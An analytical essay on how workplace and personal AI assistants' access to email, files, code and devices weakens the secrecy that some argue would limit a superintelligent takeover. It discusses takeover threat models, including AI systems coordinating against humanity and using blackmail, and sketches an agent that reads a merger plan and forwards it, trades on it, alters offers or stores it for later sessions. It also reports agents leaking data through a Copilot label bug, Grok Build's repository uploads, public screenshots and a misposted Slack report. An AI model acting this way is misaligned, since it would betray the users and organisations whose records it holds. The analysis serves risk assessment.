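# AI assistants' access to private communications and records, and what it does to secrecy

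## Why secrets limit intelligence, and how access could remove the limit

An AI assistant is a deployed AI system, usually built around a large language model, that answers questions or does tasks for a user and can read that user's material. Depending on what the user or an employer has connected, this may be email, documents, source code, meeting transcripts or the contents of a phone. An agent is an assistant that carries out several steps with tools, such as searching, sending messages or running code. The provider is the company that runs the model or the service. All of these systems depend on privileged access, meaning that someone has let them use non-public material to do their work. For example, an assistant usually needs to see a supplier's last letter to draft a reply.

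AI assistants' access to private records bears on an older dispute about how powerful a very intelligent machine could become. One side holds that such a machine would run into a secrecy barrier, meaning that however well it reasoned, it would be limited by hidden facts that nobody had given it. The facts that matter most here are strategically decisive secrets, which could settle a contest between firms, between states, or between humans and AI systems for whoever holds them. A machine might reason better than everyone else and still lose because it lacked one number in someone's private records. But people now let AI assistants read such records.

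### The optimist's argument

Timothy B. Lee made one version of this argument in late 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He disputes that a superintelligence, an AI system far beyond humans at almost every cognitive task, could take over by brainpower alone. Lee thinks chess has misled people about this, because both players see the whole board, so better algorithms and more computing power can always improve play. In running a company or fighting a war, he argues, knowledge matters at least as much as computation, and much economically important knowledge is "locked up in the brains and private databases" of millions of people and organizations. For example, he thinks militaries and weapons makers are unlikely to tell a rogue AI how to build weapons.

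Lee does not lay this out in steps, but where secrets are concerned it comes to something like the following:

1. Some contests turn on facts that their holders keep hidden.
2. Reasoning from the available evidence cannot recover those facts.
3. The holders do not give them to the AI system.
4. Therefore even a far superior reasoner lacks the facts on which the contest turns.

However clever a reasoner is, its evidence limits its chance of guessing a secret correctly. If E is all the evidence the reasoner has and s is a possible value of the secret, that chance cannot exceed the largest value of P(s | E), the probability of the most likely candidate given the evidence. If E leaves a thousand equally likely candidates, the best possible guess is right one time in a thousand. José Luis Ricón uses the simplest case in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), a fair coin, which no intelligence can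 call better than an ordinary person.

The claim is weaker for secrets that leave traces, because a brilliant reasoner comes closer than a dull one to inferring all that the evidence allows. For example, an attentive observer who notices two chief executives repeatedly flying to the same city has some evidence of a merger. Intelligence helps less when a secret leaves little evidence.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reach a similar-sounding conclusion about a different kind of ignorance. They ask whether a system with unlimited cognitive ability, still subject to physical law, could predict the future. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, which is why weather simulations become useless after about ten days. Heninger (2023) calculates this growth for a pinball table, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about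 fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks (5 to the power 12 is roughly 244 million). Measuring the starting position a hundred times more precisely extends the prediction by only about three bounces, since log 100 / log 5 is 2.9.

Nobody knows where the pinball will go, but at least one person usually knows a secret already and could pass it on in a sentence. Heninger and Johnson do not discuss facts of that sort. The optimist can take from their work the general lesson that ability cannot make up for a missing input. The work gives no reason to think that the input will stay missing when somebody has it on file. Even for chaotic systems, the result may matter less than it seems. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that chaos does limit prediction, but would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting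 humanity.

### The reply from access

The third premise of the optimist's argument fails if people give AI systems the facts in the course of ordinary work, because nobody then needs to deduce or steal them. For example, when a lawyer asks an assistant to summarize a draft merger agreement, the model reads the price in the draft.

Lee partly anticipates this. He expects the best AI for designing rockets to come from rocket companies or their partners, and the best AI for designing chips to come from chip companies, so he already assumes that firms will give their private knowledge to machines. He is reassured by the prospect of many separate AI systems, each knowing its own trade and none knowing everything. That separation is a different safeguard from secrecy, and it has its own weakness. Suppose a rocket maker and a chip maker both rent assistants that run on one provider's model. Their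 files are in separate accounts, but one company runs the system that reads both. Whether this matters depends on pooling, which means making what many sessions have read available to one knower.

In the comment thread at Understanding AI, a reply that appears to be Lee's adds a practical obstacle. Important information is scattered in small pieces throughout an organization, and if a stranger starts asking the staff oddly specific questions, the organization will probably notice and tell the staff to stop answering. This seems right about strangers, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that the organization itself installed to search its files for such specific things.

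Holden Karnofsky makes an argument close to this reply in his 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argues that AI systems of merely human ability could overpower humanity if they coordinated against it, because there could be so many of them. By his estimate, the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He doesn't claim that the copies would win by learning secrets. In effect he rejects the optimist's first premise, at least for a contest between humans and AI, since a large enough population of capable machines might win without any particular hidden fact.

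Still, parts of his scenario depend on access. He expects AI systems to spread through the economy and take part in high-level decisions at companies, and it is hard to see how they could do so without the facts behind those decisions. He also lists blackmail as one way they might recruit human allies. Blackmail generally requires knowing something the victim wants hidden, and Karnofsky does not say how the systems would learn it.

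Ricón, answering Karnofsky in the same Nintil essay, thinks that the size of the population hardly matters and that a single system with enough speed, memory and planning ability would suffice. In one of his examples, an AI breaks into a department store's customer database, recognizes the name of somebody in the United States nuclear chain of command, and learns when that person goes shopping. An ordinary hacker might overlook the name. An assistant that the store had connected to its customer records would not need to break in. But Ricón also assumes a system that perfectly remembers whatever it acquires, which assistants do not do by default.

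### Secret, dispersed and tacit knowledge

Lee bases part of his case on *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), in which the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central economic planning. Hayek focused on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty, or a manager's knowledge of which machine is idle this week. A planning board lacks this knowledge even when nobody is hiding it, because the facts are scattered among people who each hold a little, they change constantly, and statistics lump together items that differ in location and quality.

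An assistant partly avoids the last of these difficulties, because it reads the shipper's own message about the steamer rather than an average. The knowledge is still scattered and constantly changing. Running an economy from the centre would require millions of such facts at once, all of them current, while a rival in a negotiation may need only one figure. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger against a machine used to manage a whole economy than against one used to gain a particular advantage.

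Access alone would not give a model tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". An engineer who senses that an experiment is going wrong may be unable to say how she can tell, and permission to read her files won't transfer the skill. A model might acquire something like it from enough examples of her work, but it would have to learn it through trial and error.

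Four test secrets combine these properties in different ways. Two companies and their bankers and lawyers write down a merger plan at length, and it loses most of its value on the day of the announcement. An AI laboratory's training method, the recipe by which it turns data and computing power into a model, lies partly in source code and experiment logs and partly in the judgment of the people who run the experiments. It may stay valuable for months or years. A minister's negotiating limit, the worst terms the minister would accept, can be a single number. The minister may never have written it down and may change it overnight. A nuclear missile submarine survives by staying hidden. Its position is a pair of coordinates and involves no tacit knowledge. Few people have it, they keep it on networks without a connection to the internet, and it becomes outdated as the submarine moves.

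### Who would come to know

When people say that "the AI" knows a secret an assistant has read, "the AI" can mean several different things. The simplest is a session, one run of a model. Training fixes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and ordinary use does not change them. During a session the model works from those parameters and from the text in its context window, the limited span of text it can take in at one time. Private files enter the window when the user pastes them in, or through retrieval, in which software searches a store of records and adds the results. When the session ends, the model retains nothing from those files. Another session of the same model, running at the same time for a different customer, does not receive them.

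Many sessions together could hold far more information than any one of them if something connects them, such as a shared memory, a common file or messages from one to another. The provider could also gain this information, because its servers process the text and may store it. So could the customer, the organization that deploys the assistant. People in a company do not all know the same things, and a junior employee can discover the board's plans if someone has set the permissions too wide. Permission trimming, which removes from search results anything the user is not allowed to open, is meant to prevent this. An intruder may steal what the service has stored or take over a live session. A state may do the same or order the provider to hand over the records.

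### From a secret to a knower

How much of the secrecy barrier does access remove? For a given kind of secret and a given knower, the answer is a product of five fractions:

F = r × a × d × k × p

Here r is the fraction of such secrets that someone has recorded in a form a computer can read. a is the fraction of recorded secrets that an assistant can reach with the access it has, and d is the fraction of reachable secrets that some session reads. k is the fraction of the secrets read that a log, a memory or a file keeps after the session, and p is the fraction of the secrets kept that pooling brings within reach of the one knower. Each fraction is conditional on the steps before it, so a is P(reachable | recorded), not P(reachable).

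This example uses 1,000 merger plans and assumed values, not measurements: r = 0.9, a = 0.5, d = 0.2, k = 0.5 and p = 0.2. Of the 1,000 plans, 900 are on record somewhere, assistants can reach 450 and read 90, some store keeps 45, and 9 end up with the single knower. F is therefore 0.009, just under one percent, although no step removes more than 80 percent of the plans that reach it. If any one of the fractions were near zero, nearly all the plans would be kept from the single knower, whatever the other fractions were.

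The share of all company files that an assistant can open is a poor estimate of a, because people guard a merger plan more closely than most files. The calculation also covers only one organization's copy. If ten organizations hold the same plan, and each has an independent chance of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09 that a session reads its copy, the chance that at least one session reads the plan is 1 − 0.91^10, or about 61 percent. The real figure would be lower because the chances aren't fully independent. Firms that buy the same product with the same default settings will tend to expose the plan together or not at all. Even so, a secret with many holders is much less safe than the figure for any one of them suggests.

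The last two fractions don't apply to an agent that acts within its session. Suppose an agent manages an executive's mailbox, reads the merger plan there, and has tools for sending messages and placing orders. While the plan is in its context window, the agent could forward it to an outsider, buy shares, or change a figure in the next offer. The effects would remain after the session had ended and the plan had left the context window. Nobody has to store the plan or combine it with anything else, so on the assumed values the relevant fraction is r × a × d = 0.09, ten times the figure for the pooled knower. The agent could also store the plan itself, by writing it into a file that a later session will open.

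Such an agent can use only what it can read in its current session. If a scheme needs the merger plan together with something that another session read at another firm last month, it depends on information being kept and pooled across sessions. The agent must also recognize which fact in the mailbox is worth acting on, and it must have an aim that the fact would serve.

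## How workplace assistants search an organization's records

A workplace assistant reads a secret only if a user pastes it into the conversation or the assistant's search finds it. The design of that search therefore affects two of the five fractions above: a, the share of recorded secrets that an assistant can reach, and d, the share of those that an assistant reads in at least one session.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, works on records that a company already keeps there, mainly email in Outlook, chats and meetings in Teams, and files in SharePoint (shared sites for teams) and OneDrive (storage for each employee). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, considers this data the most important database its customers have. In remarks quoted in Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Cowork*, he says it holds "all this tacit information" about people,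 relationships and projects. His use of "tacit" differs from Polanyi's. Copilot may be able to find from a calendar that two executives have met the same banker every week since March, but the calendar doesn't contain the banker's sense of what the deal is worth.

### From prompt to answer

Suppose an employee types "Are we buying another company?" into Copilot. Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, the layer through which Microsoft's programs reach a customer's files, messages and calendars, along with information about who works with whom. It also searches the semantic index, a store of vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Microsoft describes the sequence roughly as follows:

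1. The app sends the employee's prompt to Copilot.
2. Copilot searches Microsoft Graph and the semantic index for relevant material that this employee may open.
3. It adds what it finds to the prompt and sends the enlarged prompt to a large language model.
4. The model writes a response.
5. Copilot consults Microsoft Graph and the index again for post-processing. According to Microsoft, this covers further searches, checks for safety, security and privacy, and the preparation of any commands for the app.
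6. The answer appears in the app.

Microsoft calls the second and third steps grounding. The software that coordinates the steps also logs the exchange for audits and legal searches, according to Microsoft's *privacy and protections*.

The semantic index matters because people rarely know the exact words in a document they have never seen. A keyword search for "buying" misses a memo that speaks only of an "acquisition". Vector search compares meanings instead, using numbers that a model has assigned so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. A common measure of closeness between a query q and a document d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

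sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q · d is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the method. Let the employee's question have the vector (0.8, 0.6), and let the index hold three documents, all with vectors of length 1:

| Document | Vector | Similarity to the question |
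|---|---|---|
| Memo, "Project Heron: proposed acquisition of Larkfield" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.936 |
| Guide to buying office supplies | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Invitation to the summer party | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 |

The memo comes first even though it shares no important word with the question. A keyword search would have found only the guide. A code name such as Heron therefore hides less than it used to, at least when the rest of the document describes the deal in ordinary language. Copilot also matches keywords as well as comparing vectors, and it ranks results partly by data about the user and the user's close colleagues, so two people who ask the same question may get different documents.

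Permission trimming determines whether the memo reaches the model. Microsoft says Copilot uses only material that the employee has permission to view, and that for encrypted files the employee must also hold the right to view the contents. If the employee who asked about buying a company isn't on the deal team, the memo drops out and the guide to office supplies becomes the best match. The answer will be useless, but it can't reveal the memo however the question is worded, because the model never receives it. This protects the memo much better than giving it to the model and instructing it not to reveal the contents, but it depends on someone having set the file's permissions correctly.

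### What Copilot can find

Microsoft divides the semantic index into two levels. The tenant-level index covers text in SharePoint across a whole organization (a tenant is one customer's separate area within Microsoft's service). The user-level index covers one person's mailbox and the documents that person works with. Microsoft's May 2026 documentation is inconsistent about whether the user-level index exists yet. It describes both levels as existing and lists users' own mailboxes and five file types as supported at user level, but it also says user-level content will come "in time". That wording may be left over from an earlier version, since the documentation also explains how quickly new items enter a user's index.

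According to the same documentation, the index excludes shared, delegated and archived mailboxes. Several employees use a shared mailbox, such as a service desk's, while a delegated mailbox belongs to one person who lets another work in it. Executives often delegate theirs to a human assistant, so these mailboxes can easily hold a merger plan.

Copilot can now read shared and delegated Outlook mailboxes in at least some settings. Microsoft scheduled the general release of Copilot Chat in these mailboxes for May and early June 2026. According to a Microsoft support article, it can summarize their contents and a delegate's calendars. In September, *Users can now access shared and delegated mailboxes in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Asböck, 2026) reported that users with a paid licence could also select such a mailbox in Copilot Chat outside Outlook. Copilot still could not send mail from the shared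 address, and it gave users no access to mailboxes they could not already open.

Tony Redmond, who writes about administering Microsoft 365, tested whether Copilot can search archived email. In *Archive Mailboxes and Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), he reports asking it for messages about a 2012 patent case in which he had been an expert witness. The messages existed only in his archive mailbox, and Copilot found and summarized them. This was one test on one account, but it is enough to show that archiving doesn't reliably hide email from Copilot. However, files that an organization archives in SharePoint do stay hidden from it.

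Copilot can probably find material that is missing from the semantic index, because it also uses Microsoft's ordinary search. For example, a merger team would normally keep its valuation in an Excel workbook. The documentation does not list Excel workbooks among the indexed formats, but Copilot may still find them.

Microsoft indexes new mailbox items almost at once and new files on shared SharePoint sites daily. Customers cannot switch semantic indexing off, but an administrator can exclude a particular SharePoint site. This also removes the site from ordinary search, and Microsoft recommends considering it only for sensitive material such as payroll.

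### One wrongly shared folder

Oversharing, meaning permissions wider than the owner of the material intended, can easily happen by accident. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026), a presentation for administrators, lists the common causes. An employee may create a site and leave it public, or share a file under a default that includes everybody. A folder may stop following the permissions of its site. Someone may also give access to a ready-made group called "everyone except external users", which in practice means the whole company.

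These mistakes are older than Copilot, but few people noticed them when finding the files took effort. In *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, Redmond (2026) calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering" and describes the AI moving freely through SharePoint.

Suppose a firm of 1,000 employees plans to buy a competitor. Twelve employees know, and they keep the plan in a SharePoint folder. One of them wants a colleague in accounts to check a spreadsheet, can't find the colleague's name in the list, and shares the folder with "everyone except external users". The other 988 employees can now open the whole folder, though none of them knows it exists.

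How many of them will actually come across the plan? If N is the number of outsiders who may open the folder and q is the chance that any one of them comes across it in a given month, the expected number is

D = N × q

All the values of q here are illustrative assumptions. Without an assistant, an employee would have to come across the folder while browsing or happen to search for the right word. If q is one in 2,000, D is 988 × 0.0005, or about 0.5, so the firm has a fair chance of avoiding a leak that month.

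Suppose that 300 of the 988 employees now get Copilot. Suppose also that in a month 5 percent of them ask about something the plan covers, such as whether their office will move next year, and that in 60 percent of those cases Copilot retrieves a passage from the folder. For these users q is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, so they add 300 × 0.03 = 9 people to D. The other 688 employees add about 0.3. D rises from 0.5 to 9.3, roughly nineteen times as many people, although nobody's permissions have changed since the mistake.

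The nine asked Copilot about their office, without looking for a merger, and it found that the office might close because of one. Copilot cites its sources, so they could then open the merger plan itself.

Permission trimming limits an assistant's results to files the user can already open. It doesn't give more people access to a confidential plan, but the assistant can make the plan easier to find for those who already have access. If the folder's permissions are right, no unauthorized person can find the plan this way, however good the search. If they are wrong, the plan was protected mostly by the difficulty of finding it, which Copilot is designed to reduce. Suppliers often reassure customers that an assistant shows users only what they could already see, which is true about access but misleading about the chance of discovery.

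The size of the effect is open to dispute. Employees could already use SharePoint's search box, so in a firm with good search and curious staff the original q may have been much higher than one in 2,000. Microsoft's ranking also favors documents from close colleagues, which may push a deal team's document far down the list for somebody in a distant department. In that case, 60 percent is too high. But q may soon rise for the 688 employees without Copilot. Topedia Blog's *Copilot Search is coming to SharePoint and OneDrive for all users* (2026) reports that Microsoft is bringing search in both services into line with Copilot's for everybody, with some AI features reserved for paying users.

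How someone overshares a file also matters. According to Microsoft's documentation on the index, a document shared through a link that works for everyone in the organization is added only to the user-level indexes of people who open the link, not to the tenant-level index. If the careless colleague had shared the spreadsheet this way, Copilot should have been far less likely to show it to strangers.

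Ke and Minasyan present two controls that act on different parts of D. Restricted access control limits a site to a named group, even if someone has overshared individual files inside it. On the merger site, this brings N back to zero. Restricted content discovery keeps Copilot and other agents from discovering a site. It reduces q, perhaps to its old level, but an employee who has the folder's address could still open the folder. A firm can apply this control quickly when it suspects a problem but hasn't found it yet. Finding the problem can take a while, because the permission report that Ke and Minasyan recommend may have to cover up to about a million sites.

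### Confidential email and what permission leaves out

Some controls are meant to keep material from the assistant even when the user is allowed to read it. A company can put a "confidential" label on an email and add a data loss prevention policy, a rule that stops software from processing or sending protected content. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that in early 2026 a coding error let Copilot Chat summarize labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite these controls.

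The fault was first noticed on 21 January, according to ITPro, so it may have begun earlier. According to Knutsson, in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February and did not disclose how many organizations the fault affected. One of them may have been the National Health Service in England, where a notice about the fault appeared on an IT support page. The health service told the BBC that only the original authors could see the emails and that no patient data was exposed, according to Shrivastava (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*.

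Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This seems right about people, since the users had written the emails themselves and there is no report of a colleague reading them. But the companies had applied the labels to keep the text away from Copilot, which processed it anyway for at least two weeks. Microsoft conceded this when it added that Copilot is designed to exclude protected content.

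Even when permissions are set correctly, permission trimming does much more to protect employees' secrets from one another than from the assistant as a whole. Suppose the merger firm corrects its folder and all 1,000 employees use Copilot. Copilot can still reach the plan in a session run by any of the twelve, though not in one run by someone in accounts. In general, some session can reach a document as soon as one Copilot user may open it. For material in places that Copilot can search, the value of a would then be close to 1 in such a firm, compared with the 0.5 assumed in the previous section's example, unless labels or exclusions take the material out.

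This does not expose the merger plan to the employee in accounts, but it matters for the provider whose servers process the text and for an agent working inside a deal team member's session. Perfect permissions protect the plan from them only slightly better than careless ones do.

### Connectors

Companies also keep many records outside Microsoft's software, in services such as customer databases and accounting programs. Connectors link an assistant to this data. Some Copilot connectors copy it into Microsoft Graph, where Microsoft indexes it with the other data there. A newer kind, the federated connector, queries the other service live. It became generally available in May 2026 (Bhatia, *Federated Copilot connectors*, 2026). The connector catalogue covers several hundred services, including Slack, Gmail, Dropbox and QuickBooks.

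This weakens a protection that companies seldom planned, which is that their records are scattered. A merger leaves traces in several places, such as a draft contract in the legal department's system, a frozen hiring plan on a project board and an adviser's invoice in the accounts. An employee with access to all three would once have had to search each program separately and notice the connection. Microsoft (2026) advertises its connectors as bringing such scattered knowledge into Copilot under people's existing permissions. The employee can then draw on all three records with one question.

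Rival assistants can read the same records. Mint's *Claude AI can now search your Outlook emails and Teams chats* reports that Anthropic opened its Microsoft 365 connector, previously limited to business customers, to all users of its assistant Claude, including those on the free plan. Claude can search SharePoint and OneDrive files, email threads, calendars, Teams chats and meeting transcripts. An administrator must consent once for the organization before employees can connect their accounts, and personal Microsoft accounts don't work. At the time of the report, the connector had read-only access.

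The difference from Copilot may be small for an employee, but it means a second provider may process the text of the merger plan. Even a firm that buys only from Microsoft doesn't entirely avoid mixing providers, since Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's version for multi-step tasks, builds on Anthropic's technology.

Copilot can now change data in other apps as well as read it. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) reports, citing Microsoft's release notes of 1 December 2026, that federated connectors can write, update and delete. The rollout had already begun in early October, according to Heil's *Copilot Cowork Governance* (2026), and Microsoft announced general availability on 9 November. What Copilot can change depends on the tools that each outside publisher offers. Microsoft has not published a list of the connectors that can write, and Xcelcor found no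 switch that turns off writing while leaving reading on.

Copilot acts under the user's account, so it can change only what the user may change. By default it shows a card with the proposed action and waits for approval, but if the user chooses "Always allow" for a tool, Copilot stops asking. Microsoft's release notes describe explicit confirmation for each action, but Xcelcor points out that the documentation permits this exception and advises administrators to plan for it. Microsoft's *Turn Copilot insights into action with connector write capabilities* (2026) adds that read-only tools are set to "Always allow" from the start, so by default Copilot asks the user before changing a record but not before reading one.

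When an assistant writes, it can also undo permission trimming without anyone breaking a rule. One of Microsoft's suggested prompts has Copilot take the cause of a software fault from an email thread, add it to the relevant tickets, and create a page about the fixes in Confluence, a wiki program. This is sensible for a software fault, but suppose a member of the deal team asks for a similar page about next year's office plans, and Copilot draws on an email about the merger. The user was entitled to read the email and write the page, but now everyone with access to the wiki can read information that was limited to the email's recipients, and other people's assistants can find it there.

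The approval card is the main safeguard at that moment, and it depends on a busy person noticing a sentence that shouldn't be there. Labels may help inside Microsoft's own programs, where text that Copilot generates can take on the strictest label of its sources. Their protection is less certain outside those programs. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* summarizes Microsoft's August 2026 guidance, in which the company acknowledges that labels and encryption have limits for some external data that Copilot uses through agents and connectors.

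## Access through source code, browsers and personal devices

A company's central index misses much of what its employees want to keep secret, including source code on a programmer's laptop, web pages behind a login and the contents of a phone. Assistants can read this material by using one person's access, and controls on the index don't stop them. For example, an administrator can exclude the merger team's SharePoint site from Copilot's search, but an agent that operates a team member's web browser can still open the site.

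### Coding agents

A coding agent writes and changes software on request, which requires reading the software first. Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, a folder that stores the current files and saved earlier versions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent can open every file in the folder where a programmer starts it, including subfolders, see recent changes, and run any command the programmer could run. It can also open files elsewhere with the programmer's permission. If the programmer asks it to fix a fault in the login system, the agent decides which files to read. In its manual mode, it asks before editing a file or running a command, but the documentation lists no such check before reading a project file.

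Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer, but the model usually runs elsewhere. The program therefore sends prompts and receives outputs over the network, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. It also sends the model the text of any file it has read.

A repository's history can contain secrets that are no longer in the current files. Suppose a programmer saves a database password in the code in March and a colleague removes it in April. The March version is still in the repository, and an agent can retrieve it with one command.

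Credentials such as passwords and access keys are common in code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain them, perhaps because programmers take less care when they expect no outsider to look. In public files that connect AI tools to other services, the company found 24,008 different credentials, of which 2,117 still worked. Setup guides for these tools often tell people to put the key directly in the file. GitGuardian sells software that detects exposed credentials, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

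A credential is a secret that gives access to other secrets, so an agent that finds one can potentially reach material it could not open at the start, possibly including further credentials. An estimate of a, the fraction of recorded secrets within an assistant's reach, will therefore be too low if it counts only the files in the project folder.

Some agents have sent far more data to the provider than the model read. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) describes tests of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, by a researcher who publishes as cereblab. The researcher put a file with a unique marker in a repository, told the agent not to open it, and intercepted what the program sent. The upload included the file and the repository's full history. In a test on a 12-gigabyte repository, the program exchanged about 192 kilobytes with the model and sent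 5.1 gigabytes to xAI's storage. Turning off the setting that let xAI use data to improve its model did not stop the upload.

The tests show that xAI received and stored the files, but not that anyone read them or trained a model on them. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no such bundle in the researcher's comparison. xAI switched the uploads off in July, and Elon Musk promised to delete the data, according to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*.

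In this case a secret could reach the provider's storage without any session reading it. If a tool copies everything, d drops out of the calculation of what the provider holds. Since d was assumed earlier to be 0.2, this change alone makes F five times as large.

Coding agents can also publish what they see. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations in public repositories. Programmers had asked agents to show that a change to a screen worked. GitHub, a code-sharing service, accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser, but the agents worked from a command line. Some therefore put the images in a public repository, where reviewers and everyone else could see them. The images showed customers' billing records and features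 that were weeks or months from release.

### Browser and desktop agents

A browser agent reads web pages, clicks and types for a user. When the user signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request in place of the password. An agent in the same browser sends the same cookie, so the site generally treats its requests as the user's and shows it whatever the user can see.

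A desktop agent works from pictures of the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, so it can use programs that have no connector, such as an old accounting system. Companies sometimes keep their most sensitive papers in a separate system because assistants have no connector to it. For example, a board might read the merger plan only on a board-papers website that Copilot does not index. If a director asks a browser agent to summarize the page, the plan still enters the agent's context window.

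The browser may also be on somebody else's computer. Business Today's *xAI Launches Grok Bot* describes an agent that runs on its own computer in the cloud and signs in to its user's websites and apps from there. The pages the agent opens reach a machine that the user's employer doesn't control, even if the user never opens them.

### Standing consent

A personal assistant often connects to a mail or file service without using a browser in this way. Instead, it asks once for permission and keeps it. The usual method works like this:

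1. The user chooses to connect an account. The assistant sends the user to the mail service's own sign-in page with a list of the permissions it wants, such as reading mail and seeing the calendar.
2. The user signs in there, so the assistant never learns the password.
3. The mail service shows a consent screen, which names the assistant and the permissions. The user clicks "Allow".
4. The mail service gives the assistant a short-lived code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. This is a string of characters that proves the user granted those permissions.
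5. The assistant sends the token with each request for mail. The service checks the token and returns the messages without asking the user again.
6. The token expires, often after about an hour. Many services also issue a refresh token, which the assistant uses to get new access tokens until it expires or somebody cancels it.

The user grants access to a whole category of material, much of which doesn't exist yet. If a banker connects her mailbox in March and is emailed a merger price in June, the March permission covers that email. Permission to read photographs also covers a picture of a whiteboard where an engineer has sketched a training method. Cancelling the permission stops further requests, but it doesn't delete what the assistant has already copied.

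An employer may not know about this access. By default, employees can let an outside app read their Microsoft 365 mailbox, although administrators can restrict this, according to Heaton's *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (2026). Heaton's consultancy sells reviews of such access. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital-rights group EFF, warns that people easily lose track of add-ons and advises checking them often.

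The other people in a conversation have no say either. Suppose a message about the merger goes to twelve people at several firms, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of having connected a personal assistant to their mail. The chance that at least one assistant can read the message is then 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72 percent. A careful firm therefore can't keep its correspondence away from assistants by itself.

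### A personal agent in the wrong channel

In autumn 2026, a report meant only for Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, appeared in a company channel after he had connected both private and work accounts to his Grok Bot agents. One agent, "Personal CFO", could read his bank accounts, and another, "Chief of Staff", had access to his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. Heaton reports that Mac told "Personal CFO" to send the monthly report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team", but it appeared in the company's "Exec-team" channel.

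Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* reports that an AI agent posted a CEO's finances in his company's Slack, where other executives could see them for about two hours. The post showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project and his recurring bills, according to *Personal AI agents are great*, a Wall Street Journal story in Mint.

Accounts of the cause differ. According to Mint, the agent confused two chats with similar names, and Mac wrote that it had handled "an ambiguous instruction badly". Heute reports that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could talk to the agent that did. Heaton reports that all of Mac's agents shared the same underlying connections, and Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reports that they shared one cloud computer. Part of the story rests on the agent's own explanation, which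 may be wrong. But nobody disputes that the report reached the channel, and no outsider had to break in.

Mac had taken some care. The bank connection was read-only, and Grok did not receive bank passwords through it, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026). This kept the agent from moving his money but did not control where the agent sent what it read. Information could also move in the other direction, such as a merger plan from a work mailbox reaching a private chat.

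### On the device or in the cloud

Running the model on the user's own device keeps the text away from the provider's servers. Windows Recall, for example, saves pictures of the screen as a person works and lets the person search them later. According to an AI-generated answer to a question from Potgieter (2026) on Microsoft's help forum, *MS Snippets Storage*, these pictures and their index stay on the device, and Microsoft neither receives them nor trains models on them. If the Windows computer is itself a virtual machine in the cloud, however, its "local" storage is in the cloud too.

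Apple and Google run their AI assistants partly on the device and partly in the cloud. Apple's devices process simpler requests themselves and send harder ones, with the data needed to answer them, to Private Cloud Compute, a cloud system that Apple designed to delete the data after answering and to keep even Apple's staff from reading it. In January 2026, Apple said that its next models would be based on Google's Gemini but would still run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute. Google runs small Gemini models on some phones and larger ones on its servers. In late 2025, it announced a cloud system similar to Private Cloud Compute for some features.

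| Assistant | What leaves the device |
|---|---|
| Windows Recall | No screen pictures, unless the computer is itself in the cloud |
| Copilot Actions in the Edge browser | Pictures of the pages it works on, which Microsoft keeps for up to 30 days |
| Apple's assistant | Nothing for requests the device can answer; otherwise the request and the data it needs |
| Google's Gemini assistant | Nothing for some tasks on the phone; otherwise the request and attached material |
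| Claude Code on a laptop | Prompts, including the text of files it has read |

The last step in the comparison may matter little for a Gmail user, because the mail was on Google's servers before any assistant read it.

On-device processing can still weaken secrecy by creating records. Suppose a message containing the minister's negotiating limit deletes itself after ten seconds. If Recall saves the screen before then, the limit stays on file. The provider doesn't have the saved copy, but anyone who gets into the minister's account on that computer might be able to read it. This raises r, the fraction of secrets on record, even if on-device processing keeps p low.

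### The AI laboratories' own secrets

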